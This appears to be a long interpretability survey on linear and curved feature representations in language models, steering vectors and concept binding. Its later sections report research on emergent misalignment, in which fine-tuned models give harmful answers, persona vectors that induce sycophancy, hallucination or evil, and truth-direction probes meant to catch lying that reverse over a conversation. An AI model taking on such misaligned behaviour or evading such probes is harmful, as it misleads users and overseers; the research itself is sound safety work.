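A single direction can't represent the cycle of the days of the week. Projecting the circle of days onto Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading, 0.62. Tilting the direction slightly breaks the tie but still leaves the days in the wrong order. Placing the days along a line in some other way doesn't help, because no linear rule could move each day to the next. Suppose the rule "one day later" turns a reading r into ar + b. Seven applications must return every day to its starting point, so a⁷ = 1, which means a = 1. Then 7b = 0, so b = 0 and the rule doesn't move anything.

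Two directions are enough to represent a feature that lies on a circle. Each of the circle's two coordinates is a weighted sum of activation entries, so a linear map from the activation to the plane recovers the whole circle. Only the last step, converting the two coordinates into an angle, is nonlinear.

The circle also breaks the rule of parallel steps. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), whose angle is closest to Thursday's. The vector that moves Monday forward a day therefore moves Friday back a day, so no single steering vector moves every day forward by one. Yet a separate linear probe for each day would work perfectly. Projecting onto Friday's direction, for example, gives 1 for Friday and at most 0.62 for any other day. The success of all seven probes would therefore not show that the days lie on a circle.

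### Finding circles in a dictionary

Engels and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to cover a circle with many latents, each pointing to a different part of it. Rebuilding the circle from two fixed axes would keep both active for nearly every day of the week, which would incur a larger sparsity penalty. Neighbouring latents on the circle have high cosine similarity, so the method links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. It then rebuilds the activations using only the latents in one cluster and checks the result for irreducible shapes.

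Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the cluster for days of the week ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and months ranked 28th. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes, and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

Some evidence suggests that the method misses them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping the latents by cosine similarity did not recover the right groups, but grouping them by how often they were active together did. The dictionaries also used more latents than each shape needed, and the parts of the shape these latents covered overlapped. For example, some latents for years responded to the last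 digit and so became active once a decade. Many different sets of latents can cover the same curve, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest may partly explain why dictionaries differ between training runs.

### Changing the day inside a model

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 prompts for days and 144 for months.

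| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than chance, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at "Monday" to the ideal circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that no other information about the original day could influence the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect disappeared after about layer 15, by which point the models had copied the day to the last token.

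The plane from the SAE cluster worked too. When Engels and colleagues used it in layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was 2.01 points above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. In layer 6, the SAE plane still put the new answer 2.32 points ahead, while the plane fitted in layer 8 left the two answers about level. This favours SAEs, because their plane was more robust than one trained on the labels.

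When the researchers moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also found that "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Olah, in the note for Anthropic that defines linearity by addition and scaling, had suggested such in-between values as evidence for one continuous feature rather than several that occur together. These experiments show that the model takes the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds days by rotating the circle.

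### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete account of how a model calculates with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the end of a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to count the characters in the line so far, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits.

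The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Researchers often call such a curve a manifold, a shape that looks like a line or a flat sheet at close range. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, usually with two active at a time. A linear probe predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though these averages don't lie along a line.

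In one prompt, the model had counted 42 characters and predicted a line break because "aluminum" would not fit. Replacing the part of the activation in these six dimensions with its average for a different character count changed the prediction. Removing the six dimensions hurt predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break.

Attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, compare the count with the line width. Each head applies a linear map to each of two vectors, then takes their dot product. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the result would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are close. If they are points on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which peaks where the points match. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to where the count is a few characters short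 of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the model's actual curves. Before the head's maps were applied, the directions for counts and widths had cosines of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine was almost 1 for a count just below the width.

One such head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but several heads with different offsets can together tell these cases apart. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces. The model therefore uses curves to reach a roughly linear decision, with a flat boundary separating words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary based on average activations ranked a place with a line break above one without in 91% of pairs.

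A single direction also makes it hard to keep many counts distinguishable. If 150 counts were spaced equally along a ray from the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first. A curve through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length.

### Why curves bend, and what their distances mean

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a more general reason for extra dimensions. The next layer begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs, and a weighted sum of one coordinate z can only rise or fall steadily with z. If z is a year and the model also stores z², the sum 2 × 1975 × z − z² peaks at z = 1975, so the next layer can detect dates near 1975 in one step. More dimensions allow narrower or more complicated peaks.

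*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found something similar in Llama 2 7B. Its method searches for any function of a value that a weighted sum of activation entries can predict. For the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books, such a sum could approximately identify individual decades. For places in the United States, it could do the same for many states.

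The 2025 theory also explains what distance along such a curve means. It assumes that each value z has a vector φ(z) of length 1, and that for nearby values the cosine is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g falls as d grows. The cosine of a vector with itself is 1, so for small d

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values. These steps add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even where straight-line distance is not.

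For dates in the calendar year, Modell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two distances in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay in almost perfect order along a curve, but the distances didn't match until the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year). The correlation then rose to 0.99. On this scale, recent years are further apart, which makes sense for a model released in 2019. But the researchers chose this scale after the simpler one failed, so the scale needs testing on other models.

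### Steering along the curve

If curves matter for behaviour, moving an activation along a curve should work better than moving it in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved activations from one answer to another along either the curve or a straight line.

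Along the curve, the model's most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any day. The table shows how much the outputs differed from the model's normal outputs, summed over the whole path.

| Answers | Along the curve | Straight line |
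|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the outputs and searched for activations that would make them change in the natural order. The search did not use the curve. The paths it found still followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

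This is good evidence that the region between the averages matters, but weaker evidence that the model calculates along the curve. The activations came from layer 28 of 32 and were grouped by the correct answer, so the model had probably done most of the arithmetic already. Both paths also end at the same point and differ only in between, so a straight line is enough to replace Tuesday with Friday. On the ideal weekday circle, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday has the right angle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 22% of the normal length. A straight path may therefore fail simply because it weakens the representation of the day too much.

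Modell steered Llama 2 7B by adding vectors that trace the curve for time, and this influenced the release year the model gave for a song, film or book.

### Onion layers

Circular and curved features stay within their own subspaces, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found several features that share the same directions and differ only in magnitude. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A GRU is a network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single vector as memory.

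Suppose a network stores sequences of the symbols a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) by multiplying the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adding the results. The sequence "aba" becomes (1.01, 0.10). The first entry is larger, so the first symbol is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.10). The second entry is now larger, so the second symbol is b. Subtracting (0, 0.10) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third symbol is a. Csordás and colleagues compare this process to peeling an onion.

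No linear probe can identify the second symbol directly. When that symbol is *b*, the second entry of the memory is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11. When it is *a*, the entry is 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01. No single threshold separates the two groups, and the first entry doesn't help because the two entries always add up to 1.11.

The researchers tested three accounts of the trained networks by trying to change tokens in memory. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

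| Assumed form of storage | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion layers | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, but only the onion account explains how. They had to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position in at most 64 dimensions, and onion layers let them reuse the same 30 token directions. Larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. The onion method also worked on the larger networks, probably because it can imitate the way they store tokens. Its success alone therefore doesn't rule out linear storage.

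The onion intervention adds the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. Steering with a vector therefore works even though a linear probe fails, which is another reason to treat evidence from steering and evidence from probing separately.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion layers too, since large models also have far more features than dimensions. They did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Onion layers suit a network that recalls a sequence in a fixed order and removes each token as it goes. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack them all into one vector. Interference between features would also swamp a layer stored at a scale of 0.01, since a typical disturbance is 0.07 in the earlier example with ten active features.

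Normalisation is a weaker objection than it seems, because it removes the overall length of an activation but preserves the relative sizes of the onion's layers. Length also has some role in transformers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that disturbing the length of activations harms different abilities from disturbing their direction by the same amount. This still falls far short of showing that a large language model contains an onion representation.

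### Subspaces in place of lines

Lee and colleagues treat both circular and onion representations as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, while Csordás and colleagues, who follow Olah's definition, treat only onion representations as counterexamples.

That definition still restricts the shape of a multidimensional feature. Features can add cleanly as long as each lies in a subspace almost orthogonal to the others. But for scaling to change only a feature's intensity, each value must have its own ray, so that the whole shape shrinks towards a single point as the feature fades. The weekday feature seems to meet this requirement. In GPT-2, the circle grows with the feature's intensity, which makes the full shape a cone, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle. The onion does not meet it, because scaling changes the value. In the example above, multiplying the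 vector for "b in second place" by ten gives the vector for "b in first place".

Each ray is in effect a one-dimensional feature for one fixed value. Olah therefore argues that probes and steering vectors for a single value, such as Tuesday, are still evidence for linearity.

The danger is that subspaces make the hypothesis too easy to satisfy. Modell and colleagues write the wider version as

activation = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

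where ρ₁ is the strength of feature 1 and v₁ is a vector of length 1 that can vary within that feature's subspace. Nothing in this formula limits the size of the subspaces. If a single feature has the whole space as its subspace, every activation fits, because any vector is a length times a direction. Even the onion networks would pass.

The hypothesis needs further limits to have content. Engels and colleagues require many sparse, irreducible, low-dimensional features in nearly orthogonal subspaces. The smallest GRUs violate this version unless one redefines a whole nine-token sequence as a single feature after the fact. The known curves in language models fit it reasonably well, because a weekday needs only about two or three of the thousands of available dimensions and a character count about six. This substantive finding favours Olah's reading for the transformers studied so far.

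The wider version of the hypothesis is much harder to use, though, because finding the right subspace doesn't reveal the shape inside it, and the vector that changes a value depends on the current value. Gurnee and colleagues could map their curve because they knew to count characters. They had made little progress with probes until dictionary features showed them which quantities to look for. For a concept such as emotion, nobody knows in advance what the coordinates should be.

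## Behaviours as directions

A behaviour is a pattern in what a model does over many tokens, such as flattering the user or making up facts. Researchers often treat behaviours as directions too. When they compute a vector for flattery and add it to the activations, the model flatters more. But the definitions that worked for male⇒female don't apply to behaviours, because they start from pairs such as "king" and "queen", and no pair of words differs only in flattery. Even a whole sentence, such as "What a brilliant question", might be flattery, sarcasm or a fair comment.

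Measuring a behaviour therefore takes a rater, usually another language model, who scores whole responses. If s(r) is the score of response r, the amount of the behaviour after a prompt x is the average score over all possible responses:

Σ P(r | x) s(r)

P(r | x) is a product with one factor per token. A steering vector changes every factor, and each token the model picks also affects the factors after it. The steering theorem for word pairs covers the odds between two tokens at a single step. It doesn't imply that adding a vector will steadily raise the average score or leave other behaviours unchanged, so researchers have to test both by experiment.

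### Making and testing a persona vector

Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the difference in means into a standard five-step method for extracting directions for personality traits, which they called persona vectors. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits, and other groups have used it with small changes.

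1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, instructions that tell it to do the opposite, and questions that give it the chance. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions. One of Zeng and colleagues' questions for the trait "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. Have the model answer every question under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
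3. At one layer, average the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer, then take the difference in means between the two kinds of answer. The result is the persona vector.
4. Choose a layer. *Persona Matters* simply takes one halfway through the model. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries many layers and keeps the one that raises the trait most while the text still scores at least 50 for coherence.
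5. Add α times the vector while the model answers new questions, and have the judge score the results. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses 20 new questions with ten different instructions, which gives 200 answers per trait.

A difference in means also picks up whatever else differs between the two sets. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical pair of prompts for formality. One asks for a professional email about the company's quarter, and the other asks for a text message to a friend about it. They differ in length and audience as well as formality. Persona vectors have a similar problem, because a model that follows an instruction to be evil is also playing a role.

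The scores also depend on the judge. *PERSONA* (2026) used three language models from different organisations to score the same steered answers for ten personality traits, at steering strengths from −1 to 2. All three gave steadily higher trait scores as the strength increased. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias, though all three could share a bias.

### Which traits respond

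Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits by how strongly a model showed them without steering and how much steering increased their scores. A trait was "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. It was "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The rest were "intractable".

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
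| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Steering worked best on traits that training normally discourages, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). All nine traits that concern carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of 17 therapist traits desirable, and those seven included all six that were natural in both models.

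Zeng and colleagues interpret natural traits as defaults, and steering as acting on departures from them. However, a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, so the small gains are partly a ceiling effect. The researchers only added the vectors, though subtracting them would have been a better test.

One of the six intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b was "evil". The model refused to write the evil answers, which left nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model (one trained further on additional data) and added it to the original. This induced the trait, although the model still refused at times. That the recipe failed therefore didn't mean the model had no such direction.

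They also added each of the 171 possible pairs of vectors for 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B. If behaviours composed by addition, each pair should have produced both traits. In some pairs of steerable traits, however, both scored more than 20 points lower than they did alone. This never happened when either trait was natural. It isn't clear how much this counts against addition, because the researchers added both vectors at maximum strength, and the combined disturbance may have been too large.

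### A shared direction for misalignment

The recipe builds a behaviour into the data. Emergent misalignment is more surprising because nobody asks for the behaviour. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, and the model then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

A shared direction would help explain this. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for misalignment in independently fine-tuned models, and used a direction from one model to suppress the behaviour in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) followed this up in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside these subjects, the three models gave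 misaligned but coherent answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

For each model, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 50 misaligned and 50 acceptable answers to the same prompts. Adding this vector at layer 23 increased the number of misaligned answers in all three models, from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the financial one, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports one. These samples are small, and the researchers caution that the vectors may also reflect differences in content or style. The three vectors also resemble each other partly because they were all computed from the same answers, which came from the medical model.

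Evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests that the direction exists before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) searched for the latent that best steered an ordinary model towards misalignment. In the model's original training data, the texts that activated this latent most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Jailbreak prompts that give the model a new character also activated it. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" latent and argues that it represents a kind of character rather than a single trait. If so, fine-tuning on bad medical advice may teach the model to play someone who would give such advice, and that character's views may also affect the model's answers on other subjects.

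*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on four open models. Steering single latents made ordinary models misaligned up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The web pages most closely linked to these latents were often stories about villains and domination. But fine-tuning strengthened several kinds of latent, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety. "The misalignment direction" may therefore be the sum of many changes that usually occur together.

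*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the changes that fine-tuning made to activations on the training prompts and on unrelated ones, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly added a similar vector everywhere. Yet the amount of misalignment varied between questions, and activations from before the fine-tuning helped predict it, so the effect of adding the same vector evidently depends on the activations it is added to. Haseeb and Tahir also mention a direction that influences whether models refuse requests.

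### When steering fails

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun investigated why, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. One set measures short-sightedness by asking whether the model prefers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions, by subtracting activations at the answer letter, and tested it on 500 others. Braun measured success by how much the vector changed the score of the short-sighted answer relative to the other one.

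Using the same questions, Tan and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that steering often moved individual answers the wrong way, partly because models favour certain answer letters. Behaviours that were hard to steer in LLaMA-2 also tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model, which suggests that the problem lies mostly in the behaviours or the questions about them.

Braun found two measurements that predict how well steering will work before it is tried. One is the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences averaged to make it. Behaviours with higher average cosines were easier to steer. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and its cosine with each is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average, (1, 0), points in the same direction, but the cosines are only 0.32 because most of each difference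 cancels out.

The other measurement projects all the activations onto the steering vector and calculates how well the two kinds of answer separate:

d′ = (difference between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

If both groups have bell-shaped distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies 2% of examples when d′ is 4 and 31% when d′ is 1. Steering was again more reliable when d′ was higher. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

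This is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. Low agreement could also mean that the questions in a set measure several different things, each of which might be well represented by its own direction. Multiple-choice questions also reduce a behaviour to the choice of one token. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which uses the same separation measure, notes that vectors from such questions had shown only limited transfer to open-ended answers.

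Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two reasons why a direction might not carry over to a new context. It may have picked up something that merely went along with the concept in the original data, or the model may represent the concept differently in the new context. Their method, CARE, therefore learns one shared direction w₀ and an additional direction w_z, at right angles to it, for each context z:

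P(concept present) = σ(w₀ · h + w_z · h + b)

where h is the activation, b is an offset and σ turns any number into a probability. In a new context, one can use w₀ alone.

One test used directions to identify whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of plural subjects had a relative clause, as in "the boys that the father visits", and 95% of singular subjects did not. The table shows each direction's accuracy in Ministral, a 3-billion-parameter model, as this pattern changed.

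| Direction | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| Linear probe | 93% | 51% | 7% |
| CARE, shared direction only | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The usual methods had found a direction for relative clauses. Few real datasets are this lopsided, but the example shows that high accuracy on similar data is weak evidence of what a direction represents.

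The results for toxic language were less dramatic. Karlekar and colleagues trained on statements about eight groups of people, and 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people. When they shifted the emphasis to each of the other groups in turn, in Ministral the difference in means was right 69% of the time and the shared direction 79%. Across three combinations of model and layer, the shared direction was also the best detector in 11 of 15 tests on groups absent from training. Adding the context-specific part often improved steering, which suggests that some of the differences between contexts are real rather than noise.

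### Truth directions and drift over a conversation

The context can also change within a single conversation. Many researchers have looked for a truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones, partly in the hope of detecting when a model is lying. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores can reverse during a conversation.

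They used yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question with both answers. A linear probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" learned to predict whether the answer was factual. To see how well it separated the answers in a given context, they added up the differences

(reading of the factual answer) − (reading of the non-factual answer)

over all the questions. A negative total means that the probe mostly gets the answers the wrong way round.

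In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The total became negative, as it did for a direction for ethics. This probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for all later probes, so that the direction had to identify true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

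The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the conversation's topic, non-factual answers came to read as more factual than factual ones. The model's own answers changed too, as the table shows.

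| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% | |

The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the "correct" answers about a model's consciousness are debatable. The researchers inserted both conversations as if Gemma had written them, but a conversation it did take part in gave similar results. When two copies of a model argued in the text over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

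This pattern suggests that the direction tracks something like "true according to the character now speaking". Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation, rather than a change in what the model believes. They cite experiments on artificial data by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), in which a truth direction emerged because true statements tend to occur near other true statements. A model that learned truth this way might treat a claim about chakras differently after a page of similar claims.

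The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to it. The study covers few conversations, and because the readings were taken after the answer, they don't show that the direction influences what the model says. In a separate experiment that steered the model before it answered, the same vector sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A lie detector can therefore mistake a false statement for a true one exactly when the conversation has gone wrong.

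### One vector for four tasks

These failures could mean that researchers have not yet found the right directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) makes a more basic objection, with two experiments on widely used language models.

In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector and four strengths. At each strength, adding the vector steered the model towards a different task and not the other three. One task was to respond with negative sentiment. In the other experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, and whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. He found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them to make the desired responses more likely while limiting other changes to the model's predictions.

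The argument runs as follows.

1. If features are linear in Olah's sense, a longer vector means more of the same feature, and the sum of two vectors means that both features are present.
2. Researchers generally accept that a vector represents a behaviour if adding it reliably produces the behaviour.
3. By that standard, v represents four different behaviours depending on its length, which breaks the rule about scaling.
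4. By the same standard, the sum of the other two vectors represents neither of their behaviours but a third one, which breaks the rule about addition.
5. So researchers can't assume that the directions they steer with are linear features, and should rely on thorough tests of each intervention instead.

Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure, that probes and steering often work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. He objects to assuming linearity by default, especially in safety work.

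One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because an optimiser searching a space of thousands of dimensions can find vectors with strange effects that the model would never produce by itself. Hewitt sees no reason to call differences in means or SAE directions more natural. He argues that an average of activations is also a strange object, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. He thinks anyone who believes naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

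The reply is a strong argument against treating successful steering as sufficient evidence. The comparison of steering quality is less persuasive, because a vector can steer a model well without being something the model uses. The objection is about what the model's own activations contain, which better steering doesn't establish.

The second premise also has a gap, because a vector that steers for a task may be a mixture of several features. Such mixtures can behave like Hewitt's vectors even if every feature is perfectly linear.

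| Vector added | Reading for task 1 | Reading for task 2 | Reading for task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| v₂ | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here v₁ produces only task 1, v₂ produces only task 2, and their sum produces only task 3, even though each reading for the sum is the sum of the readings for v₁ and v₂. Changing the strength α of a single vector can also change which behaviour appears, if the model shows the behaviour with the highest score. Suppose an ordinary reply has a score of 0, behaviour A a score of 2α − 1 and behaviour B a score of 4α − 4. The model then gives an ordinary reply at α = 0, shows A at α = 1 and shows B at α = 2.

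These examples don't show what happened inside Hewitt's models. Later layers are nonlinear and could also respond quite differently to different steering strengths. But the experiments refute linear features less clearly than they refute the idea that any direction that steers a model towards a task is that task's feature. A defender of linear features would still need a way to tell a single feature from a mixture without assuming in advance which it is. This is close to what Hewitt asks for.

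### Causing, using and being

The statement "this is the model's flattery direction" can mean that adding the vector causes flattery, that the model normally uses the vector when it flatters, or that flattery in the model is nothing more than this vector. Most steering experiments support only the first claim.

A vector can change a model's behaviour without accurately detecting the concept. Karlekar and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-2. When they reversed the link between plural subjects and relative clauses, the difference in means misclassified 94% of subjects, yet intervening along it made the opposite verb form about three times as likely as the original. Conversely, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in attention-head outputs that give high readings when a concept is present but suppress the concept when researchers add them.

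To show that a model uses a direction, we have to interfere with the model's own computation. Haseeb and Tahir came close to this with their misaligned models. They found the five attention heads that pushed each model's activations furthest along its misalignment direction, and replaced the heads' outputs with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

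| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial advice | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Extreme sports | 42% | 11% | 43% |

The answers were at least as coherent as before. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, and exchanging their outputs between models preserved much of their effect. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the misalignment, although it comes from only nine prompts. It is less direct evidence about the direction, because replacing a head removes everything the head adds, not just the part along that direction.

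The claim that a behaviour is one particular vector is much harder to support. If some direction n has no effect on the later layers, steering with v and with v + n gives identical results, so steering can't show which vector is the behaviour. Similarly, Braun found that seven ways of writing the prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well.

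Shukla tested the claim in *Behavior Is Not Representation* by decomposing steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents. If a vector encodes a concept, the latent for that concept should be among its largest components. That latent was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The result may partly reflect poor labels or a poor dictionary, since different dictionaries give different latents for the same model. Even so, it means that one can't assume a vector's effect on the output describes its contents.

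A single name may also cover several behaviours. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models while the models either answered questionnaires about their appetite for risk or carried out risk-taking tasks. They tried nine ways of making the steering vector. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the actions, so a vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may have little effect on how cautiously it acts.

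## Combining concepts: roles, relations and intermediate steps

A model that reads "dog bites man" has to record who bites whom as well as the three concepts. If its activation were the sum dog + bites + man, "man bites dog" would produce the same activation, because order doesn't change a sum. Addition works for a French text about a woman because both properties belong to the same text, but it fails when properties belong to different things. For example, "a red circle and a green square" has the same sum as "a green circle and a red square". Researchers call recording which concept, or filler, goes with which role "binding".

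### Three ways to bind

Let dog be (1, 0) and man be (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. The plain sum is then (1, 1) for both sentences.

The simplest remedy is to give each combination of word and role its own direction. With one entry each for dog as biter, man as biter, dog as victim and man as victim, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). This fits the linear representation hypothesis if each combination counts as a feature. But 10,000 nouns in 10 roles would need 100,000 directions, and the directions for dog as biter and dog as victim would be unrelated. A model whose training text showed sharks only as biters would have no direction for shark as victim.

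A second remedy is to give each role a matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the result as

representation = Ax + By

where x is the biter's vector and y the victim's. Suppose A copies a word's two entries into the first two of four places, and B copies them into the last two. The sentences again become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), but the same two matrices now work for every word, so "shark" needs only one vector. The roles don't need separate places either. In a space with many dimensions, two random matrices send the same words to nearly orthogonal vectors, so the roles can share all the dimensions in superposition. The price is more interference, because there are now twice as many directions.

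The third, older remedy comes from *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), a response to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks could not adequately represent structured objects such as sentences. Smolensky gave each role a vector, as well as each filler, and bound a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The result, called a tensor product, is a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the fillers represents the whole structure.

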